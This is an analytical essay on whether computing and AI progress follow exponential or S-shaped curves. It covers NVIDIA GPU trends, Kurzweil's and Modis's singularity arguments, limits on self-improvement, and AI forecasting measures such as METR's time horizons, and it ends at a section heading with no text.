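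### Speed per accelerator chip

The GPUs that run most AI systems are accelerators, which are chips specialized for one kind of calculation. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 datacenter GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025, and fitted an exponential to each measure. They treated each number format separately because shorter formats are faster but less precise.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
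|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 |
| 64-bit speed, GPUs with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.05 |
| 64-bit speed, GPUs with few | 20% | 3.79 |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 |
| Price at release | 15% | 5.03 |
| Power | 4.6% | 15 |

The best GPU of each year improved slightly faster, with 16-bit speed rising 69 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this nearly matches the rate for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked. But those processors didn't need much more power or money to get faster, and GPUs do. The best GPU of 2007 used 171 watts and the best of 2025 uses 1,100, while top-end prices rose 23 percent a year.

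The speed of NVIDIA's GPUs in 64-bit arithmetic peaked in 2022 with the H100 and has since fallen. The B300 of 2025 has so few 64-bit units that AMD's best GPU of the same year is 63 times as fast in this format. AI doesn't need 64-bit precision, so NVIDIA uses the space for other things. AMD can evidently still build chips that are fast in this format, so the fall doesn't reflect a technical limit, but someone who plotted only this measure could easily mistake NVIDIA's marketing decision for one. The TOP500 list uses the same format, so the decision also makes NVIDIA's newest chips less useful for climbing the ranking.

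GPU memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing speed. The number of 16-bit operations a GPU can perform for each byte it can fetch from memory has grown by about 32 percent a year, or about 150-fold over 18 years. Programs that spend most of their time waiting for data have therefore sped up much less than 16-bit arithmetic has.

### Why the GPU trend may slow

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that these rates will continue. Many of the gains came from changes that chipmakers can't keep repeating, such as lowering precision. NVIDIA's GPUs gained 16-bit units in 2016 and now support 4-bit numbers. Halving the length of a number usually doubles the speed, but 4-bit numbers can be halved only twice more, and shorter numbers lose accuracy. The 16-bit trend includes a jump of this kind, because the earliest GPUs had no 16-bit hardware and appear in the data with their 32-bit speeds.

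In 2017 NVIDIA introduced tensor cores, specialized units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Together with 16-bit hardware, they raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. If that gain happens only once, the best GPUs' underlying growth over the 18 years was closer to 48 percent a year than to 69 percent.

NVIDIA has also started to build each GPU from two large pieces of silicon, because present lithography machines can't make a single piece much bigger. This doubles the speed of what NVIDIA sells as one chip, but it also roughly doubles the silicon. Speed per dollar and per watt therefore improve little, except that smaller pieces are less likely to have defects, which saves some money.

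These steps account for much of "Huang's law", a claim named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In Huang's 2024 version, AI performance rose about 1,000-fold in eight years, or 138 percent a year. That figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on a 2016 chip with 4-bit arithmetic on a 2024 chip. The shorter format accounts for a factor of four. Sparsity, a shortcut that works only when at least half of the numbers are zero in a certain pattern, accounts for a factor of two, and the second piece of silicon accounts for another. Without these gains, which multiply to 16, the growth is about 66-fold, or 69 percent a year, and that still includes the introduction of tensor cores.

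The exponentials that Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted can't show whether growth has begun to slow, because an exponential has the same growth rate throughout. Comparing the H100 of 2022 with the Rubin GPU of 2026 gives a rough idea of whether it has.

| Speed compared | H100 | Rubin | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In each chip's fastest format (8-bit and 4-bit) | 2 × 10^15 | 3.5 × 10^16 | 105% |
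| In 16-bit arithmetic | 1 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 | 42% |
| In 16-bit arithmetic, per piece of silicon | 1 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 | 19% |

Two chips are too few to establish a trend, and NVIDIA has been designing mainly for the shortest number formats. Still, a fourfold gain in 16-bit speed in four years is well below the long-run rate, and half of it came from the second piece of silicon, so the doubts look reasonable. For AI models that work well with 4-bit numbers, however, progress has been faster than ever.

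### Speed per watt and per dollar

For the best GPU of each year, 16-bit speed per watt grew by 55 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, doubling every 1.6 years. Recent growth has been slower here too. The H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt, and the B300 performs about 2 trillion, if its 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, as is usual. That is an improvement of 13 percent a year over three years. Much of the increase in speed per chip has come from using more electricity.

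Across all the GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41 percent a year, doubling about every two years, and 32-bit speed per dollar grew by 31 percent a year. They didn't adjust prices for inflation, which would add two or three percentage points to these rates. The prices are uncertain because NVIDIA rarely publishes prices for its best chips and large customers negotiate their own. They had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of this calculation.

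Studies from Epoch AI in 2023 and 2024 found slower growth of 30 percent a year for both formats. They covered 170 devices from several makers and treated tensor cores separately from ordinary ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two kinds of core because they compete for the same space on the chip. Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49 percent a year for 2023 to 2025 is higher than either long-run figure. But growth was very uneven in those years, and the period is too short to show that the trend has sped up.

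The conclusion that Rieber and Muehlhauser reached in 2014 has therefore held, although not by their measure, which was the number of instructions per second that a dollar bought in ordinary processors. They worried about dark silicon and about the industry's failure to move to larger wafers, which would have made chips cheaper. Chipmakers never made that move, but computations per dollar kept growing exponentially because a lot of computing moved to GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once and use less of their power for anything else.

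For AI, the cost of a result has fallen even faster than the cost of an operation. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tracks the cost of running language models on tests of science, mathematics and programming from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. The paper estimates that better algorithms alone cut the price to about a third each year, a larger reduction than hardware produced. The cost of running the most capable models rose over the same period because they are bigger and do more computation per question.

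### One technology, two curves

The same GPUs can illustrate either a finished S-curve or an exponential, depending on the measure charted. Clock speed rose only from 1.35 gigahertz in NVIDIA's first datacenter GPU, the C870 of 2007, to just under 2 in the H100 of 2022. Over the same period, peak speed rose almost 3,000-fold, from 0.35 trillion 32-bit operations a second to 990 trillion 16-bit ones. The faster clock contributed a factor of about 1.4, and the increase in cores from 128 to 16,896 contributed a factor of 132. Tensor cores and the shorter number format account for the remaining factor of about 15.

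The right measure of computing power depends on the work. Simulating a long chain of events, where each step needs the result of the one before, depends mostly on single-thread speed, while training an AI model depends on cheap parallel arithmetic and memory bandwidth. A forecaster in 2004 who treated clock speed as computing power would have correctly seen that clock speed was levelling off, but wrongly concluded that computing power was too. A forecaster who counted only total operations would have missed the ceiling on clock speed, which mattered a great deal to anyone whose program couldn't run in parallel.

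Parallel and specialized chips have limits too, but different ones from the limit that stopped clock speeds from rising. A chip with more cores needs more silicon and more power, so its buyer pays for part of the improvement. A specialized unit is useful only for the calculations it was designed for. Operations per dollar have kept growing despite these limits. Growth per watt and per piece of silicon has been slower recently, which suggests that a slowdown would show in those measures first.

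In the table, "slower exponential" means that growth has continued at a lower rate for at least several years. Some of these measures may turn out to be approaching ceilings.

| Measure | Past rate | Present rate | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | 30% a year, 1971–2004 | 2.5% a year, 2004–2024 | Ceiling, set by heat |
| Single-thread speed | 52% a year, 1986–2003 | About 12% a year, 2020–2025 (Apple) | Slower exponential |
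| Disk density | 31% a year, 1971–2009 | 10% a year, 2011–2025 | Slower exponential |
| Disk price per gigabyte | Exponential fall for about 30 years | Fell 11% a year, 2013–2022 | Pause, then a slower exponential |
| DRAM capacity per chip | 59% a year until 1998 | 17% a year, 2010–2023 | Slower exponential |
| DRAM price per bit | Exponential fall, slowing before 2014 | Rising in early 2026 | Pause, caused by a shortage |
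| Total speed of the TOP500 | 84% a year, 1993–2013 | 40% a year, 2013–2026; 4.4% in the latest six months | Slower exponential, with spending moving to AI clusters |
| NVIDIA GPUs, 64-bit speed | 40% a year, 2007–2025 (GPUs with many 64-bit units) | Falling since 2022 | Design choice |
| NVIDIA GPUs, 16-bit speed | 62% a year, 2007–2025 | 42% a year, 2022–2026 | Exponential, possibly slowing |
| NVIDIA GPUs, 16-bit speed per watt | 55% a year, 2007–2025 (best GPUs) | 13% a year, 2022–2025 | Slowing; too early to tell which kind |
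| AI chips, speed per dollar | 41% a year, 2007–2025 (NVIDIA, 16-bit) | 49% a year, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | Exponential, but uneven |

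## The exponential in singularity forecasts and the S-curve objection

Price-performance has kept growing roughly exponentially while clock speed and several other measures slowed. Kurzweil dates the singularity by combining this trend with an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs and a judgment about how much would transform the world. Modis's objection is about the price-performance trend.

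### Kurzweil's double exponential

For his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted the speed per 1,000 inflation-adjusted dollars of 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. The points curved upward even on a logarithmic scale, so growth was faster than exponential. By his reckoning, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this a double exponential, and he fitted it with this formula:

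log10(S) = 6·3.4^((year - 1900)/100) - 11

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The formula gives 10^-5 for 1900 (one calculation every 28 hours), 2.5 × 10^9 for 2000 and 10^16 for 2023. The doubling time shrinks from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 8 months in 2045.

The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), derives this kind of growth from a simple model. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, because engineers use today's computers to design the next ones:

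V = c1·W

dW/dt = c2·V

Together these give dW/dt = c1·c2·W, an ordinary exponential. The second level of growth comes from money. If spending on computing grows as c3·e^(c4·t), and knowledge grows in proportion to both spending and computing power, then

dW/dt = c1·c2·c3·e^(c4·t)·W

Knowledge in the model now grows at a percentage rate that itself rises exponentially. If spending levelled off, that rate would stop rising, and growth would return to an ordinary exponential. Nothing in the equations could make growth slower than that, so the model assumes, without giving a reason, that there is no ceiling.

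*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also considers hyperbolic growth, which would become infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil rejects it because matter and energy are apparently finite and because a double exponential matches the data. His singularity is therefore not a mathematical one. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of the same book, he writes that growth rates will stay finite but look nearly vertical to people with unenhanced brains.

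The early part of the curve is doubtful. Doubling every three years would have improved price-performance about a thousandfold between 1910 and 1940, but Nordhaus found that rapid growth began only around 1940. If he is right, the data contain one abrupt change from slow to fast growth, and fitting a double exponential across that change would make it look partly like steady acceleration. An exponential with one change of rate also fitted Nagy and colleagues' data about as well as a double exponential.

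### Growth since the forecast

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that the computing power a dollar buys, after inflation, grew about 11,200-fold in the 18 years after 2005. That is a doubling every 16 months, the same rate he gives. He also writes that it grew 1.6 trillion-fold from 1959. The table compares the doubling times these figures imply with those from his 2001 formula.

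| Period | Doubling time, 2001 formula | Doubling time, 2024 figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–2005 | 18 months | 20 months |
| 2005–2023 | 12 months | 16 months |

Kurzweil's figures show growth speeding up, but much less than the formula requires. The formula gives a gain of about 220,000-fold from 2005 to 2023, 20 times the gain he reports. In 2001 and 2005 he wrote that price-performance was doubling every year. His 2024 chart starts in 1939, and he describes its trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth.

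### A brain for 1,000 dollars

In 2001, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The 2005 appendix uses 10^16, on the argument that a program could reproduce what each brain region does without copying every cell. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10^19. Under his formula, that thousandfold increase delays the forecast date by only about eight years.

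Both texts predicted that 1,000 dollars would buy one brain's worth of computation around 2023. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* lists the prices and speeds of several chips from about that time. The best value in the list is 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second per 1,000 dollars, for NVIDIA's H100 in 8-bit arithmetic with the sparsity shortcut. The list omits the tensor cores of the RTX 4090, a 1,600-dollar graphics card. With them, the card performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 4 × 10^14 per 1,000 dollars. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of at least 24. An 8-bit operation may also not be equivalent to one of Kurzweil's calculations.

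When growth is exponential, a large error in the predicted level can mean only a small error in the date. If hardware doubles in performance every 16 months, it closes a 24-fold gap in about six years, so 1,000 dollars would buy 10^16 operations a second around 2029. Kurzweil's forecast that a supercomputer would match the brain by 2010 was closer. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 operations a second in late 2011, and China's Tianhe-2 passed 2 × 10^16 in 2013.

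Kurzweil doesn't claim that hardware alone is enough to produce intelligence. He expected researchers to develop the software partly by scanning the brain and copying its methods. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He first published that date in 1999 and has kept it since.

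### Why 2045

The 2045 date depends on much more computing power. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* lays out the steps with page numbers. Ten billion human brains, at 10^16 calculations per second each, total 10^26, and in the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy that much capacity. If the world then spends $1 trillion a year on computing, roughly what Kurzweil said it was already spending in 2005, each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

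By the same reasoning, the machines built each year would match the computing capacity of all living people in the early 2030s. Kurzweil doesn't call that the singularity, because he thinks it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He got 2045 by choosing a higher level and finding when the curve would reach it, so the mathematics alone doesn't single out that year. The date is also slightly early, since the book's own appendix puts 10^26 calculations per second per 1,000 dollars at around 2049.

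The date also depends heavily on growth continuing to speed up. Starting from the RTX 4090 in 2023, hardware needs about 38 doublings to reach 10^26 per 1,000 dollars. That would take until about 2073 at a constant 16 months per doubling, or until about 2089 at the 49 percent annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for recent AI chips.

In 2024, Kurzweil kept the date but redefined the event as people extending their minds "many millions-fold" by connecting them to computers. A million brains' worth of computation is 10^22 calculations per second. At 16 months per doubling, 1,000 dollars would buy that in about 2056, and 100,000 dollars would buy it about nine years earlier. Requiring less computation has therefore made up for much of the missing acceleration.

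### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Faster computers don't necessarily make the whole economy grow faster. In a 2015 paper, published in final form in 2021, Nordhaus asked whether cheap computing was pushing the economy toward an economic singularity, in which growth accelerates without limit.

Whether cheaper computing speeds up overall growth depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, above all labor. If they can do so easily, businesses respond to falling prices by buying so much more computing that its share of total costs rises. The fastest-improving input then makes up more and more of the economy, and overall growth speeds up. If computers can't easily replace other inputs, purchases rise too little to offset the falling price. Computing's share of costs then shrinks, and the inputs that improve slowly limit overall growth.

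Nordhaus derived several signs that should appear if the economy were heading toward a singularity, such as accelerating productivity and wages and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Most were absent. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that the economy would not reach the singularity until about 2100 or later.

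His data end before companies began to use language models widely, so they would not show a recent change. But the tests are still useful because they are designed to detect effects on the economy. A forecaster who watches only price-performance could see a perfect exponential for decades while nothing else accelerated.

### The knee of the curve

Modis (2011) argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* that every exponential that describes real growth is the early part of an S-curve. He considers this the simplest and most fundamental objection to the exponential, and then tries to calculate how much growth can remain.

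Modis starts from Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it becomes explosive. *The Six Epochs* put computing at the start of the knee in 2005, and *The Singularity is Nearer* says the world entered the steepening part in the early 2020s. Modis points out that an exponential has no real knee, so he gives the word a more useful meaning, the moment when a growing technology starts to have a very serious impact on society.

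Modis argues that this moment must fall within a narrow range. A process below about 10 percent of its ceiling can't yet matter much, just as a rabbit can still eat a tree seedling that has reached less than a tenth of its final height. Above 13 percent, the S-curve is visibly below the exponential, so nobody would still take the growth for exponential. He then looks at three examples:

| Growth process | Moment he chooses as the knee | Share of the ceiling |
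|---|---|---|
| Total oil produced in the United States | Early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all horses | 7% |
| World population | About 1850 | 8% |
| Transistors per microprocessor | About 2012 | 11–12.5% |

A process at 7 percent of its ceiling can grow about fourteenfold before it stops. Modis concludes that no trend now at its knee has enough growth left to produce a singularity.

If computing reached its knee in 2005, as Kurzweil said, price-performance has already exceeded the fourteenfold limit on later growth. According to Kurzweil, it rose 11,200-fold by 2023. Even at 30 percent a year, the slowest of the recent estimates for AI hardware, it would have risen about 110-fold.

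The argument fails because a technology's effect on society depends on what people can do with it, not on how far it is from its ceiling. Modis's own list of the most important events in history includes the internet, which he dates to 1995. Intel's Pentium Pro processor, released that year, had 5.5 million transistors, and IBM's Telum II has 43 billion. Computing was therefore already changing society when processors had about 0.01 percent as many transistors as they have since reached, far below the supposed minimum of 10 percent.

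His three examples don't establish the range either. He chose the date of each knee himself, and for transistors the ceiling came from his constraint that growth would end by the late 2020s. Only someone who already knows the ceiling can say that a process is at 7 or 13 percent of it.

Kurzweil's *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* gives a better account of what a knee could be. The early internet grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, and ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million. The two stretches look identical on a logarithmic chart, but only the second changed everyday life. Kurzweil is describing the threshold at which a technology becomes important, and you can't locate it from the shape of the curve.

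### Modis's 28 milestones

Modis's other argument concerns the pace of change in general. In 2002 he collected lists of the most important events since the Big Bang from sources such as the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The lists contained 302 events, which he grouped into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. *The Six Epochs* reprints these clusters as evidence that evolution and technology keep accelerating, so both sides of the dispute use the same data.

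To turn the milestones into a curve, Modis defines a milestone's importance as the amount of change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumes that all 28 are equally important. The change brought by each is then inversely proportional to the wait that follows:

change = importance/(years until the next milestone)

| Recent milestones | Date | Years until the next |
|---|---|---|
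| Printing press, scientific method | 1461 | 316 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1777 | 123 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1900 | 50 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | |

He fitted two curves to the change per milestone, an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve. They describe the past about equally well, but their forecasts have nothing in common:

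| Future milestone | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential forecast is for a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, observes that none of the five milestones due by 2021 has appeared. He concludes that the pace of change has peaked and will soon decline.

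The missing milestones are evidence against Modis's exponential, which Kurzweil never proposed. That curve grows exponentially with the number of the milestone, not with time. Each milestone brings 2.1 times as much change as the last, so each wait is less than half as long as the one before. In calendar time that is hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejects. Kurzweil has also called it "utterly invalid" to extend his milestone chart into the future. But if the chart can't be extended, it is weak support for his claim that acceleration will continue.

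The case for the logistic is no stronger, because the slowdown appears in only one interval. The waits between events more than halved each time, from 316 years to 123 to 50, but the last was 45 years. A different choice of events would remove the slowdown. Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer as a separate milestone, 14 years before the World Wide Web, and on that chart the waits keep shrinking.

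The logistic also has its midpoint at the last milestone, with growth 50.1 percent complete. This could simply be the bias that Sandberg and colleagues found in fits to unfinished growth. Modis's curve for American economic output in his 2012 chapter was also almost at its midpoint, and he forecast that growth would progressively slow from 2013. Growth after inflation averaged about 2.4 percent a year from 2012 to 2024, up from 1.8 percent over the previous twelve years.

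### Who chooses the milestones

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) raised the problem of selection early, asking in *Postscript Re* whether such trends were predictive at all or whether forecasters were connecting the dots between arbitrarily chosen events. Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument* that adding more machines to his charts only made the exponential trends clearer, and asked whether anyone imagined that a calculating device from 1901 could beat one from 2001. This reply is fair for computers, whose speed and price anyone can check, but it doesn't help with milestones, because nobody can measure whether the printing press was as important as the first flowering plants.

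Modis concedes much of this. One of his sources gave no dates, so he supplied them himself. Another list consisted of his own guesses, and he admits that the other lists heavily influenced both those dates and his guesses. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates. Modis also suggests that the acceleration might be an illusion, since people remember recent events better than distant ones. A friend told him he should have included Facebook, and he wonders whether anyone will remember it, or the internet, in a thousand years.

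Combining many lists doesn't correct for a bias toward recent events, because people living in the same era compiled all of them. A shared bias would also produce the agreement among fifteen lists that *The Six Epochs* treats as evidence that the acceleration is real.

In his update, Modis answers a different objection, that cosmic events don't belong on the same list as human inventions. He reports that the fit hardly changes without the first two milestones, or without all the milestones before humans, because the data depart from an exponential only after the fall of Rome. But that makes the result depend even more on the last few milestones, which are the hardest to judge.

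Modis also argues from physics that complexity must eventually fall. When someone stirs cream into coffee, the pattern is simple at first, complicated halfway through, and simple again once mixed. This argument applies to closed systems, which exchange nothing with their surroundings. He acknowledges that the world his milestones describe is an open system, and technology on Earth runs on energy that keeps arriving from the sun. The coffee example is therefore no reason to expect technological change to peak around 1995.

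The next milestone won't quickly settle whether the exponential or the S-curve is right. Modis suggests that advances in AI, robotics and other fields could together count as the milestone due in 2033. If historians instead date an AI milestone to 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the wait after 1995 was 27 years, much longer than the 14 years the exponential predicted. But that wait would still be shorter than any earlier one on the list, so change would still have been accelerating after its supposed peak.

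### Where the ceiling lies

Kurzweil replies to Modis that growth in computing will bend into an S-curve only long after the singularity, so the bend doesn't matter to the forecast. Whether he is right depends on how the ceiling of that curve compares with the level of computing the forecast requires.

Suppose a forecast depends on hardware with 1,000 times today's performance, and that performance at first doubles every two years. The table shows how long a logistic curve takes to reach that level with different ceilings.

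| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Years to reach 1,000 times today's level |
|---|---|
| None | 19.9 |
| 10,000 | 20.2 |
| 2,000 | 21.9 |
| 1,100 | 26.8 |
| 900 | Never |

An S-curve with a ceiling ten times the required level reaches that level about four months later than the exponential does. The delay is about log2(1/(1 - s)) doubling times, where s is the required level as a fraction of the ceiling. It is one doubling time when the required level is half the ceiling, and about three and a half when it is 91 percent. So proving that a ceiling exists doesn't refute the forecast. Showing that growth has been exponential so far doesn't support it much either, because the exponential and the S-curves look nearly the same for the first decade.

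Kurzweil's forecasts for his two dates require very different levels of computing per 1,000 dollars, so the same ceiling can permit one and rule out the other. The energy limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for present chip technology implies that computing could become about 2,300 times cheaper than on an H100. Without sparsity, an H100 performs about 6.6 × 10^13 8-bit operations a second per 1,000 dollars, so the ceiling is around 1.5 × 10^17. Matching one brain requires 10^16, about 7 percent of the ceiling, so the ceiling would delay it by a couple of months. The level for 2045, 10^26, is more than 600 million times the ceiling. Ho and colleagues' estimate could be off by a factor of five or more, but both conclusions would still hold.

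Kurzweil expects other technologies to replace present chips, so the relevant limits are the general ones. By Landauer's principle, a machine that erases one bit per calculation and performs 10^26 calculations a second must give off at least 290 kilowatts of heat at room temperature. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would use $1,000 of electricity in about 35 hours. Running one year's forecast production of these machines would take about 15 times as much power as humanity now uses for everything. The 2045 level therefore requires reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, and nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

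Modis expects computing power to level off at least 25 orders of magnitude below the 10^50 operations a second that Kurzweil considers ultimately possible, because people will stop wanting more, as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. That would still allow up to 10^25 operations a second, a billion times Kurzweil's estimate for a brain. Even if this limit applied to all the world's computers combined, it would allow many machines with as much computing power as a person, but not the singularity Kurzweil forecasts for 2045.

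### Limits on runaway intelligence

Kurzweil also expects intelligent machines to speed up progress by designing better ones. Two computer scientists have given reasons why that process might level off even if hardware keeps improving.

In 2016 Toby Walsh argued that self-improvement may have diminishing returns. If a machine's first redesign makes it 50 percent more intelligent, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence approaches but never exceeds twice the starting level. If each redesign instead adds a constant percentage, its intelligence grows without limit. Walsh shows that a machine able to improve itself need not improve without limit, but he has no data on how fast the returns diminish.

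He adds that some problems get harder faster than computers improve. If the time to solve a problem doubles with each item added to it, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Exponential growth in hardware speed then gives only linear growth in the size of the problems it can solve. This limit applies to exact solutions by a fixed method, and machines can often avoid it by using a better method or accepting an approximate answer.

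Marcus Hutter (2012) distinguished faster thinking from better thinking. If the researchers who improve computers are themselves programs, and computing speed doubles every two years of their own time, then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physical limits on computation would stop this before speed became infinite, so the runaway phase could only be the steep part of a bounded curve. The programs might not notice any acceleration, because their whole world would speed up with them.

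Better thinking may have a ceiling too. Hutter and Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as an agent's average success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which would need infinite computing power, has the highest possible score on that scale, so any real machine's score must level off below it. But nobody knows where people fall on the scale, so the ceiling could be just above human intelligence or very far above it. Large differences in ability can also produce only small differences in a bounded score. For example, a chess program that already wins 99 percent of its games can gain only one more percentage point, however much stronger it becomes.

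## Hardware limits and sigmoid fits in forecasts of AI

Many forecasts of AI treat computation as an input and estimate when developers will be able to afford enough of it. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, to estimate how much computation would be needed to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model added a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of the research that improves chips and software. In 2025 the research group Forethought considered separately how far software, chip design and chip production could still improve.

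### Hardware as one factor among several

In forecasts of this kind, price-performance is multiplied by other quantities that can also grow:

effective computation = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a system achieves with each operation. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled.

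Suppose a forecast requires a million times today's effective computation, spending stays constant, and price-performance follows a logistic curve that starts out growing by about 49 percent a year. The table shows how long it takes to reach the required computation under different hardware ceilings, first if algorithmic efficiency triples every year and then if it stays the same.

| Hardware ceiling, as a multiple of today's price-performance | Years if algorithms improve threefold a year | Years if algorithms don't improve |
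|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 34.6 |
| 2,300 | 9.2 | Never |
| 100 | 9.5 | Never |
| 10 | 10.6 | Never |
| 1 (no further progress) | 12.6 | Never |

With rapid algorithmic progress, even a complete halt in hardware progress delays the forecast date by only about three and a half years. Without rapid algorithmic progress, any hardware ceiling below a million rules out the forecast. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption about algorithms. Algorithmic progress must also have a limit, since every task takes some minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows that minimum for most of what AI systems do.

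### Algorithmic progress at Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms, as 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

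Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). If the world's AI chips are equivalent to 15 million H100s, together they could perform 10^26 operations in under two hours at peak speed. The chips belong to many companies and are busy with other work, but one training run of this size uses a tiny part of them.

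A forecaster therefore can't infer a limit on AI from a limit on hardware. If Kaplan is right, a plateau in hardware price-performance would remove the smaller of the two contributions to recent progress.

But it might also slow the larger one. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which uses it to find and test new algorithms. Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. If training runs stopped growing, developers would no longer get the extra benefit of scale.

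Davidson asks whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves through software alone, with a fixed supply of chips. He concludes that scale-dependent algorithms make this less likely, but probably not by much. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, which is too short a time for growth in scale to explain much of the measured gain. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

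Kaplan's article also presents a curve for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. This curve is bounded for a different reason. Nobody can predict perfectly what a person will write next, so the loss has a floor above zero. But pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at tasks such as writing code. The loss could therefore level off while the finished models kept improving.

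### METR's time horizons

AI capability itself might level off, whatever happens to its inputs. Ordinary test scores are a poor way to detect this because they can't exceed 100 percent. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure with no maximum.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on them. The shortest took about a second and the longest many hours. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted this curve to each model's results:

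p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person an hour, regardless of how long the model takes.

The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Kwa and colleagues extended that trend to forecast a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. They considered a logistic curve, but because the trend showed no sign of leveling off, they thought it "essentially impossible" to predict a plateau.

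The formula connects this exponential to the S-curves of ordinary tests. If β is 1, the odds of success are h/t, so they double whenever the horizon doubles. The table covers one-hour tasks, with the horizon doubling every four months.

| Month | Time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 minutes | 11% |
| 4 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 33% |
| 12 | 1 hour | 50% |
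| 16 | 2 hours | 67% |
| 20 | 4 hours | 80% |
| 24 | 8 hours | 89% |

The success rate follows an exact logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, while the horizon grows exactly exponentially, but both describe the same progress. Real models behave roughly this way. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time is about a fifth of its time horizon, close to the quarter that a β of 1 would give.

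*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody can settle whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. This is also a reason not to read too much into the shape of either curve. A trend in time horizons describes task length, which matters in its own right, but doubling that length need not mean doubling some underlying ability.

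### A sigmoid fitted to 15 models

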